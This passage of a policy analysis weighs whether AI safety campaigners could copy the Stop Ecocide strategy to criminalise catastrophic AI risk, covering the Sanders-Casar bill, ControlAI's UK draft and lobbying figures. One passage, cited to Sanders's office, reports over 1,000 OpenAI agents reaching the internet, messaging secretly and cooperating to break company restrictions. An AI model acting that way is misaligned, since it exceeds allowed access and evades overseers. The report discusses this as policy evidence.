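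Prosecutors might find it easier to prove that an AI executive knew of the danger than that a mining executive did. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported that some of the AI industry's most prominent leaders warn of potentially catastrophic risks. It also quoted a software engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Mining executives seldom give such warnings about their own dams. But a law that let prosecutors use these warnings as evidence would give people in the AI industry a good reason to stop making them.

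### A model for enforcing a treaty

The ICC might also be a useful template. Pearce's *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) considers how states could enforce a treaty pausing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The treaty might, for example, cap the computing power used to train a model. Most earlier proposals drew on arms control, but the bodies that verify weapons treaties deal mainly with governments, whereas private companies and researchers would be the ones breaking an AI treaty. The ICC is the leading example of an international body that enforces obligations on individuals.

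Pearce would borrow the principle of complementarity, under which national authorities would handle most cases and an international body could step in when a government protected its own company. The Rome Statute's detailed rules on cooperation would also be useful, because a single violation might involve a data centre in one country, researchers in another and a head office in a third. International oversight would also help close what Pearce calls a loophole, in which a company develops a forbidden system in one country and profits from it in another.

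The ICC's cooperation rules work less well in practice than they appear to in writing, because states have failed to hand over many suspects. Pearce does not present the court as best practice, though, and thinks its political troubles are worth studying.

Pearce also does not propose a new crime at the ICC. Pearce thinks it "improbable" that states would put dangerous AI development under an international criminal court. The ICC tries people, while an AI treaty would more likely target companies, and the court's existing crimes may seem far more heinous than developing AI beyond a legal limit. Pearce suggests penalties like those in the EU's AI Act, under which prohibited systems can bring fines of €35 million. American sanctions on the ICC have since made Pearce's judgement about states look sounder.

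### A duty on governments

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that every state already has a legal duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They base this duty on the right to life in human rights law combined with the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should not put off preventing a possibly irreversible harm just because scientists are uncertain about it. They consider the precautionary principle a general principle of international law. They acknowledge that scientists disagree about how large the extinction risk is, but say it is generally thought to be above zero.

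This would be a duty of governments, not a crime that a person could commit. If a state ignored it, other states or a human rights body might hold the state responsible, but nobody would go to prison. The two approaches can still support each other. A government could fulfil the duty by making it a crime to risk a catastrophe, and campaigners could cite the duty when arguing that the government must act. Vanuatu has used both approaches on the environment, with its climate case at the International Court of Justice and its ecocide proposal.

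The argument is attractive because it doesn't require an amendment or 84 votes. However, lawyers disagree about whether the precautionary principle binds states in general, and a duty to regulate doesn't specify how strict the rules must be. A government could require companies to publish safety plans and say that it had complied.

### Twenty years for building superintelligence

In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, wrote a model law called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined permits for AI developers with civil and criminal liability for those who did not comply, as the blogger Zvi described in *RTFB*. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go further and forbid some systems altogether.

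Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from the day of the announcement, defined superintelligence in two ways. A system would qualify if it could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It would also qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

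The sponsors seem to have narrowed the first part before they introduced the bill. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. ABC News likewise reported that the system must exceed human ability. A model that equals people at most tasks would therefore be illegal under the September summary, but not necessarily under the bill. This matters for models such as Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the announcement. The company's president said Astra might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

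The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, which, according to Stan, means systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a sentence the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

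McKinnon compared postericide to drunk driving, and the comparison suits this bill even better. Police measure the alcohol in a driver's blood against a limit that legislators set by studying how many people drunk drivers kill, and they do not have to show that the driver was about to hit anyone. The bill's limit of 10^25 operations would work in much the same way, and investigators could estimate whether a company had passed it from how many chips it used and for how long. But there are no accident statistics for superintelligence, so the limit is a guess about where the danger begins. A developer who found a more efficient method could also train a dangerous model without reaching the limit.

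The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objects to the whole idea. Its *Sanders Casar AI ban would sacrifice American innovation competitiveness* (2026) called the ban "a profound mistake", because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. These benefits are a stronger reason to be careful about what to ban than to ban nothing, unless one thinks that the risk of catastrophe is very small or that the government could not reduce it.

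The bill had not become law by December 2026. ABC News thought it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules. It will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Does the bill ban AI that people already use?

In November 2026, the libertarian magazine Reason made a more specific objection to a separate part of the bill. That part lists six "precursor" characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

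Sanders and Casar said in their press release introducing the bill that today's models can do both of these things. Reason concluded that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies are already developing. It added that the criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. It also noted that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" (AI repeatedly designing better AI) only once and never defines it.

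The objection is strong because the bill covers systems that "greatly accelerate" AI research as well as those that automate it. This weakens a defence the sponsors could offer, that a model automates research only if it does the whole job without people and that current models merely help. The press release also makes that defence awkward for them. Read literally, the ban on possession could also apply to a university that had downloaded a capable enough model.

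Sanders and Casar do not appear to have answered Reason directly, but they might accept that the bill covers existing models. Casar said in a statement from Sanders's office that AI models had already become too powerful for anyone to control properly, and that Congress should ban such systems immediately. The bill's breadth would be more of a problem in court, where defendants are entitled to know in advance what the law forbids, and where a prosecutor would have to choose which of the many people who make, fund or own such models to charge.

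In an interview released on 11 November, Casar also suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he said should be a priority in the next Congress and might win some Republican support. This would avoid outlawing a model merely because it can hack. But the current bill does not define recursive self-improvement, so the drafters of the narrower one would have to decide how much of the research a machine may do before its owners commit a crime.

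### Up to life in Britain

The British bill, which Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026, does contain criminal offences, and its maximum sentence is much harsher. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* noted that bills like this, which individual members introduce without government support, very rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government will not back the ban but is considering narrower measures against national security risks.

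ControlAI wrote its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* with the help of Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition does not compare AI with human intelligence, so a program that outperformed every living mathematician would be legal if it could do none of these things.

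A developer may not know whether a system is this dangerous until it exists, so the draft also covers steps towards building one. It lists four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technologies, all without meaningful human direction. Work designed to materially improve one of these skills counts as helping to develop superintelligence. So does work on automating AI research, which is also a separate offence with the same penalties.

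Reason's objection therefore applies in Britain too. Suppose a security company trains a model to break into computer networks on its own, so that clients can find their weak points. On a literal reading of the offence, the company's engineers could face life imprisonment even though nobody there wanted to build a superintelligence. A judge would have to consider each person's role and seniority and would presumably be far more lenient, but the offence still looks broader than its purpose requires.

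ControlAI's draft also defines recklessness more broadly than the ecocide panel does. Under the panel's definition, someone who does not know about the danger cannot commit ecocide. Under the draft, people are reckless if they fail to give a substantial risk due consideration when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have done so. The AI executive with the worried safety team could not protect herself by leaving their report unread. A prosecutor would not have to prove that the risk was one in ten, because the draft presumes a substantial risk whenever someone's work is materially connected with a real improvement in a precursor skill. If she had also ignored the government's prescribed precautions, that would normally be enough to show she was reckless.

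ControlAI's draft departs furthest from the ecocide definition in its treatment of benefits. Under the ecocide definition, the benefits of a lawful act can excuse the damage it does to nature. Under ControlAI's draft, a person who intentionally works towards superintelligence cannot use as a defence that they meant to produce "benefits of any kind" or followed a voluntary safety code. This avoids the weighing of benefits against damage that Winter dislikes in the ecocide definition. It also makes no allowance for companies whose main ambition is to build such systems, whereas the ecocide panel took care to allow for ordinary mining and fishing.

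A company with worldwide turnover of £10 billion could be fined up to £1 billion. If it carried on, it would owe up to 5% of its average daily turnover, about £1.4 million, for each further day. The court would also have to confiscate the model and the software and equipment behind it, and would normally order their destruction. For a company whose main asset is the model, losing it might do more harm than the fine.

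ControlAI also tries to address McKinnon's worry about concealment. Its draft would require the government to create a scheme under which developers who took the required precautions could report accidental results without fear of prosecution. Whistleblowers who acted in good faith and tried to prevent a breach would get immunity. This should encourage developers to report accidents, but a company that broke the law on purpose would still have a strong incentive to hide it.

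The offences in ControlAI's draft apply only if a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom. An American executive who directed a laboratory in London could be guilty, but one whose company did all its work in California could not. For work done elsewhere, the draft would require the government to seek an international ban on superintelligence, with monitoring and inspections. Sanders and Casar also want international agreements, along with export controls. Neither ControlAI's draft nor Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill proposes seeking a new crime at the ICC.

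## How much of the strategy have AI safety campaigns already used?

AI safety campaigners have won over many legislators but have barely begun most of the other steps that Stop Ecocide took. They have no agreed name for the crime, no independent legal definition and no government that wants to propose it to other states. ControlAI has got furthest, persuading more than 125 British lawmakers to sign a statement about the dangers of superintelligence, though the statement does not mention a crime.

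| Step | Stop Ecocide | AI safety campaigns by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A name for the wrong | "Ecocide", in use since 1970 | None in general use |
| An expert text | A definition by a panel of twelve lawyers (2021) | ControlAI's own draft bill, written with one parliamentary lawyer's help |
| Legislators' endorsements | Votes in the European and Belgian parliaments | Signatures from individual lawmakers, mainly in Britain and Canada |
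| A sponsor state | Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa, later joined by the Democratic Republic of Congo | None for a crime. Britain wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. |
| A formal proposal | Before the ICC's members since September 2024 | None between states. Legislators have introduced bills in Britain and the United States. |

### No word like "ecocide"

Campaigners who use the word "ecocide" are accusing someone of wrongdoing. AI campaigners mostly talk about "superintelligence" and "extinction risk", a technology and a danger that nobody can be charged with. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported that Lake, a Welsh MP who supports ControlAI, would call for limits on "runaway machine intelligence", a phrase that makes the machine sound responsible.

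Scholars have suggested the names "postericide" and "omnicide", but ControlAI uses neither in its campaign statements. Stop Ecocide tested the word "ecocide" on the public, whereas nobody seems to have tested names for an AI risk crime.

### A bill instead of a panel

No organisation is known to have commissioned a panel of lawyers to define an AI risk crime. The nearest equivalent is the draft bill that ControlAI wrote with Daniel Greenberg's help. According to its *Campaign Statement*, ControlAI presented the bill to the prime minister's office. An MP can introduce a bill straight away, which is one advantage over the ecocide panel's definition.

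But the bill would be hard to use in other countries. It defines superintelligence by the damage a system could do to the security of the United Kingdom, so a foreign government would have to rewrite it. It also lacks the authority of the ecocide panel's text because a campaigning organisation wrote it.

ControlAI also defines superintelligence in several ways. Under the draft bill, a system that could disable the British police might qualify even if it posed no threat to other countries. It would not qualify under ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, whose definition also requires the ability to "upend international stability". ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* defines the term as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". Politicians can therefore support the cause without supporting any particular text, whereas Stop Ecocide's supporters can all quote the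 same definition.

The experts who support AI campaigns are mostly scientists. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and the machine learning researcher David Krueger have both endorsed ControlAI's Canadian campaign. They can tell a government that the danger is real, but a criminal lawyer would have to work out how likely a catastrophe must be before someone who risks it deserves prison.

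### Two statements from 2025

Experts and public figures have also called for limits on AI without drafting any themselves. On 22 September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel Prize winners, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. They also asked for robust enforcement of the agreement and an independent organisation to implement it.

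According to *Global call for AI red lines*, an encyclopedia entry, the signatories suggested possible red lines, such as bans on lethal autonomous weapons, AI systems that copy themselves without human help, and the use of AI in nuclear warfare, but did not choose which to adopt. This probably made the call easier to sign, but it left the hardest part, choosing the lines, to governments. They had not reached an agreement by early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline. Some of the suggested lines would also need more work before they could become crimes. For example, legislators would have to decide who is criminally liable when an AI system copies itself.

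In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a more specific demand. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025), written by a signatory of an open letter, apparently this one, describes the letter's aim as an international prohibition "for the foreseeable future".

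Neither group of signatories proposed a crime, although a government could enforce either demand with one.

### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

ControlAI started approaching British lawmakers in late 2024, when it had no contacts in parliament. Its staff write to politicians they have never met, meet those who agree, brief them on the risk of human extinction, and ask them to sign. They then encourage signatories to speak publicly and act in parliament. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), wrote that many of the lawmakers had never heard of the risks of superintelligence before these meetings.

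The number of signatories passed 100 in December 2025, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. It reached 125 by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In August ControlAI still gave the figure as "over 125", so either recruitment had slowed or the organisation had not updated its total.

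About 48.5% of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting signed after it. If all 160 meetings were with different people who had not yet signed, the meetings would have produced about 78 signatures, and the other 47 or so would have come by email or before a meeting began. The success rate is high, but politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the invitation. The 125 signatories make up about 9% of all British parliamentarians.

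Mass emailing has worked much less well. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures.

### Is that fast?

In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do good cost-effectively, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They looked at how many supporters each campaign recruited, how long it took, how many staff it had, and what other advantages it had. Two of the eight are hard to compare with ControlAI, because the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected pledges from local councillors and Greenpeace collected them from voters. The table shows the other six, with monthly averages calculated from the post's figures.

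| Campaign | What it counted | Number | Period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | MPs who signed a motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
| ControlAI | Members of all UK legislatures who signed its statement | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 |
| People's Pledge | MPs who backed a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour | MPs and peers who backed a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 3.7 |
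| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | MPs who signed letters against net zero policies | About 50 | 3 years | 1.4 |
| Results UK | Members of the parliamentary groups it works with | 375 | 40 years | 0.8 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Conservative MPs who joined, at its peak | 130 | 15 years | 0.7 |

The study concluded that ControlAI's campaign was among the fastest and most resource-efficient it found. This is roughly right, but the ranking depends on who is counted. ControlAI had signed up only about 46 members of the House of Commons, or three a month, which is less than half the pace of the People's Pledge. Zero Hour had one or two people working on parliament and gained between 1.9 and 3.7 supporters a month per person. ControlAI had about three and gained 2.6 per person, so the two campaigns were about equally efficient.

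ControlAI had a harder start than the People's Pledge or Zero Hour. Boris Johnson backed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, and 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. Zero Hour began after parliament had declared a climate emergency. The study found only one sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI by the time ControlAI started.

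The authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. They disclosed this, and that ControlAI had a chance to comment on their draft. Their figures for ControlAI came from ControlAI. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but the authors' conclusion that ControlAI deserves more funding needs a second opinion from someone less involved.

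### What the signatures are worth

British signatories agree that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The study rated this a demanding request, which seems too strong because it mostly asks ministers to keep a promise they have already made. Signing does not commit anyone to supporting a ban, let alone prison sentences.

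Signatories can also want different things. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords and one of the campaign's leading supporters, said that success would include "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities" (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). She also wants guardrails and formal recognition of the threat from superintelligence. A government could easily make the investment without adopting the guardrails.

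A letter of 11 September 2026 is much better evidence of support for a crime. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Alex Sobel's bill, which would make developing superintelligence a crime, and to pursue an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They were therefore supporting an AI risk crime, at least in principle. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The letter had about three-quarters as many signatories as ControlAI's milder statement had in Westminster by May, which suggests that many of ControlAI's supporters will go further when asked.

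Ministers, who would decide whether Britain proposed a new international crime, are harder to reach than backbenchers. According to the study, public records from October 2024 to December 2025 show at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, compared with about one with ControlAI. These meetings do not prove improper influence, since ministers are supposed to meet businesses.

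### Debates and a power to switch AI off

ControlAI's supporters have secured time in parliament. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk in January 2026. In the 8 January debate, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative who had signed the statement, was due to ask how the government was keeping advanced AI "safe and controllable". The House of Lords Library notes that his question cited a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, about autonomous systems that might escape human control. One peer urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to champion an international agreement banning it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026).

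Lake was due to lead the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI on 19 November. He planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems and for Britain to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to lead international cooperation. Such debates do not oblige the government to change its policy.

Sobel and ControlAI had already tried to change the law in March 2026, with an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. It would also require a report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. Eleven other MPs from the Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru parties co-sponsored it.

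The amendment would give ministers a power but would not create a crime. The Commons had not considered it when the study appeared. On 30 November the government said it would pass the cybersecurity bill and table its own amendment on whether the new rules should cover government services, but it did not mention a power to shut down AI.

### Canada and Germany

ControlAI has used the same method in Canada and Germany, with one staff member in each country. Miotti reported that the number of lawmakers briefed there rose from about 50 to more than 100 in the two months to March 2026. The Canadian parliament also held a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, at which Miotti and other campaigners testified.

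By August ControlAI had more than 30 Canadian supporters. They agreed to far more than the British supporters did, because ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada calls on the country to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, a party that runs only in Quebec. The published list names twelve other people, so one party's decision probably accounts for most of the total. ControlAI gives no figure for German supporters.

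By May, ControlAI had met 18 members of the US Congress and briefed people in more than 90 congressional offices, with the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff in the country. It hopes to work in all the G7 countries, a group of large, rich democracies, whereas Stop Ecocide started with small island states.

### Is Britain a sponsor state?

On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree on the principle that humans always retain control over AI. He warned that AI able to improve itself without human direction would be a dangerous tipping point. Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek agreement on a "Manchester Compact", which has four guardrails, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

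- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain would be a much more powerful sponsor than Vanuatu. It will set the agenda for a year at the G20, which, unlike the ICC, includes both the United States and China. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, can also supply technical expertise. It will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

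But Burnham is not proposing a crime, or even a ban. The announcement includes no penalties and does not specify whether the compact would be binding. Sobel's bill would make it an offence to automate AI research, which Burnham called a tipping point. Under the compact as announced, a company might be able to continue that research if it disclosed the risks, admitted inspectors and showed that people could still intervene. The G20 also works by consensus and has no court, so any enforcement would be up to national governments.

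The speech therefore resembles Vanuatu's 2019 appeal to ICC members more than its 2024 proposal for a crime. In both speeches, a government named a danger and asked others to discuss it, without offering a legal text. But Vanuatu had already asked ICC members in 2019 to consider a crime, whereas Burnham's government has considered a ban on superintelligence and declined to support it.

ControlAI might claim some credit for the compact, because the September letter had asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency in this way. He had also just heard from the AI Security Institute about the growing risks and spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a recent attack on Britain's welfare department appeared to have involved AI tools. These events probably influenced him more than the letter, since he used the forum it proposed but did not adopt its main demand.

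### Proposals at home but none abroad

No government is known to have proposed an AI risk crime to other states. ControlAI does not plan to go through the ICC. Miotti wants countries to pass their own bans and then negotiate agreements, enforced by inspections and sanctions, like those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, also recommends a ban in Britain first and then a coalition of states.

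At the national level, AI campaigners have moved quickly. ControlAI had a criminal bill before the British parliament less than two years after it first wrote to lawmakers, while Stop Ecocide took seven years to get its proposed crime before the ICC's members. ControlAI's step was easier, because a single MP can introduce a bill but only a government can propose an amendment at the ICC. Sobel's bill was scheduled for its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on 13 November, but bills introduced the way his was often get no debating time on the scheduled day.

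## Could AI safety advocates copy the strategy, and should they?

AI safety groups could probably copy Stop Ecocide's campaign as far as a formal proposal at the ICC, since that takes only a respectable legal text and one willing member state. The later steps would be even harder for them than for Stop Ecocide, because most of the leading AI developers work outside the court's jurisdiction and AI is improving much faster than the court's members change their treaty. National criminal law looks more promising, although it has its own risks.

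### How the two causes compare

| Condition | Ecocide | Catastrophic AI risk | Easier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Poisoned rivers and felled forests | AI systems that broke into other companies, but no catastrophe | Ecocide |
| Agreement among experts | Little dispute that the damage is real | Many warn of extinction, others doubt it | Ecocide |
| Definition | Hard, because much lawful business damages nature | Hard, because nobody knows where the danger begins | Neither |
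| Possible sponsor states | Islands already losing land to the sea | Most countries, but none has yet lost anything comparable | Ecocide |
| Jurisdiction over producers | Many mines and forests are in ICC member states | Most leading developers are in the United States and China | Ecocide |
| Opposition | Many industries, mostly quiet | Very rich companies, and governments that fear losing a race | Ecocide |
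| Number of likely defendants | Thousands of executives | The leaders of a few companies | AI |
| Proof of knowledge | Mostly internal documents | Internal documents and executives' public warnings | AI |

AI campaigners have only recently had incidents to point to. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI worked out how to reach the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and cooperated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. A legislator can grasp an incident like this more easily than a forecast. But it shows only that companies can lose control of AI, and an opponent can reply that nobody died.

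In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, former British defence secretary Des Browne compares the danger of superintelligence with a fear some scientists had before the first nuclear test in 1945, that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne points out that leading AI scientists offer no such reassurance about superintelligence.

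His comparison suggests a narrower offence, which would punish developers who went ahead without a credible calculation of the risk. A prosecutor would not have to prove how large the risk was. However, there is no accepted method for the calculation, so a company could commission a calculation that gave the answer it wanted.

Experts agree less about AI than about pollution. ControlAI's *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk* recounts that hundreds of AI experts signed a statement in 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Pearce cites a survey in which most experts put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. But according to *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, people do not yet see AI as dangerous in the way that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons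 are.

People who accept that AI is dangerous may still doubt a proposed remedy. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) concluded that the book argues far less fully for its claims that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments need one now than it does for this prediction. Advocates of criminalising the creation of catastrophic AI risk must also show that punishing individuals would help.

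Defining the crime is hard in both cases, for different reasons. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) notes that the law cannot easily define in computational terms how closely a machine resembles a human mind. Legislators can count computing operations instead, but existing drafts set different thresholds. Sanders and Casar's bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. A draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, would forbid training above 10^24. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models above 10^25 operations, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

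Most countries have no leading AI company, so there are many possible sponsors. In a proposal on the online forum LessWrong, eva b argues that most middle powers have an interest in stopping anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. In September 2026, world leaders at the UN called for restraint in the race to build it. In *Statement*, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but thought the situation required practical solutions.

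None of those leaders is known to have asked for the creation of catastrophic AI risk to be made a crime. Vanuatu was already losing land when it began calling for ecocide to be criminalised, whereas *From Slaves to Synths?* describes states as keen not to miss out on AI's benefits. A poor country may hope for cheap medical advice from AI more than it fears extinction. It may also hesitate to offend the United States over a danger it has not yet felt.

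Jurisdiction is a bigger problem, because the ICC could reach a laboratory in London but not one in California or Beijing. It could also do little about the industry's suppliers. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) explains that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. The Netherlands belongs to the ICC, but the Rome Statute generally punishes people who assist a crime only if they mean to facilitate it. ASML's managers would therefore be innocent if they merely wanted to sell machines. Export controls are a much better way to restrict this supply than criminal trials.

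The opposition would also be richer. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* puts the market for CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, at about $10 billion when governments agreed to phase them out. Nvidia, which designs most of the best AI chips, is worth trillions. This compares a market's sales with a company's value, but the gap is still enormous. Stop Ecocide could assure mining companies that it wanted to stop only the worst conduct, while a ban on superintelligence would forbid what several AI companies openly hope to build.

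### Executives who have described the danger

A prosecutor of ecocide might have to monitor thousands of mines, plantations and oil fields. Only a few companies could plausibly build superintelligence soon, so a law against creating catastrophic AI risk would work if it influenced perhaps a few dozen people.

Several of those people have publicly described the danger. The chief executives of leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Miotti notes that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has repeatedly called superhuman machine intelligence the greatest threat to humanity's existence, yet describes his company as "a superintelligence research company". Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. An executive who said that and then released a dangerous model could hardly claim to have thought the model was well understood.

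The companies have also described how a careful developer would behave. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in 2025 Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate without adequate safeguards. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. If one of them kept developing such a system anyway, a prosecutor could hold it to its own stated standard.

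These statements would not settle a case, though. Under a test like the ecocide panel's, a prosecutor would have to prove the executive knew that a particular act was likely to cause the harm. An executive who signed a statement about AI in general could reply that they were worried about less careful rivals. A warning from the company's own testers about the specific model would be much better evidence.

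Executives may also stop giving warnings. Browne thinks they already "prefer to cloud the issue" in the hope of avoiding regulation, and the threat of prison would give them a stronger reason to do so. That would matter more for AI than for mining. Stop Ecocide International's *About* describes knowledge of environmental risks as extensive and readily available to both policymakers and industry. Governments know much less about unreleased AI models.

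### Nine years is a long time in AI

Stop Ecocide took four years from its founding to publish a definition and seven to get states to propose the crime. After more than nine years, the ICC's members have still not adopted it. The table applies the same intervals to an AI campaign that began in December 2026, and also shows the fastest schedule the rules allow.

| Step | Stop Ecocide | AI campaign at the same pace | Fastest possible AI campaign |
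|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | 2017 | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| Expert definition | June 2021 | End of 2030 | July 2027 |
| Proposal by states | September 2024 | End of 2033 | August 2027 |
| Adoption at the ICC | Not by December 2026 | After 2035 | December 2027 |
| First members bound | A year after they ratify | After 2036 | Early 2029 |

If the experts who expect the ICC to adopt ecocide as a crime in 2030 are right, a campaign to criminalise creating catastrophic AI risk would succeed at the end of 2039 if it moved at the same pace.

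AI developers are unlikely to wait. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason. If the new pace held, the seven years before a state proposal would bring as much progress as about fourteen years at the old one. The estimate covers only one company and well-specified tasks, and progress could slow. But OpenAI's president has already suggested that one of its models may count as artificial general intelligence.

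Miotti sees a second deadline. Training the most powerful models now takes huge data centres, which inspectors can find in satellite images. He thinks that as algorithms and chips improve, building superintelligence could within a few years require so little equipment that nobody could monitor it. A ban introduced after that would be much harder to enforce.

Nobody knows how far away superintelligence is. A British minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 that there was "considerable debate around the timelines" for both artificial general intelligence and superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). A campaign as slow as the ecocide one would be quick enough if superintelligence is thirty years away, but if it is five years away, the ICC's members would receive the proposal after somebody had built it.

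An AI campaign could shorten the early steps a good deal by starting with the drafting panel. The ecocide panel finished its text just seven months after it was announced, and most of the four years passed before the foundation commissioned it. An AI campaign could also look for a sponsor while the lawyers were drafting, which might remove much of the three-year gap between the ecocide definition and Vanuatu's proposal.

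Advocates have much less control over the later steps. On the fastest schedule, a state submits the text in August 2027, the Assembly takes it up and adopts it at its next annual session, and some members ratify it within weeks. This is legally possible but extremely unlikely. Members have been far slower to ratify even the amendment on starvation.

A disaster could change that. MIRI argues that governments often lack the will to adopt a policy until it suddenly appears, and that a crisis or near miss could prompt rapid action. A government that wanted to act within weeks would probably use whatever text already existed. This is a good reason to write a careful definition now, even if no state is ready to propose it.

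### The case for trying

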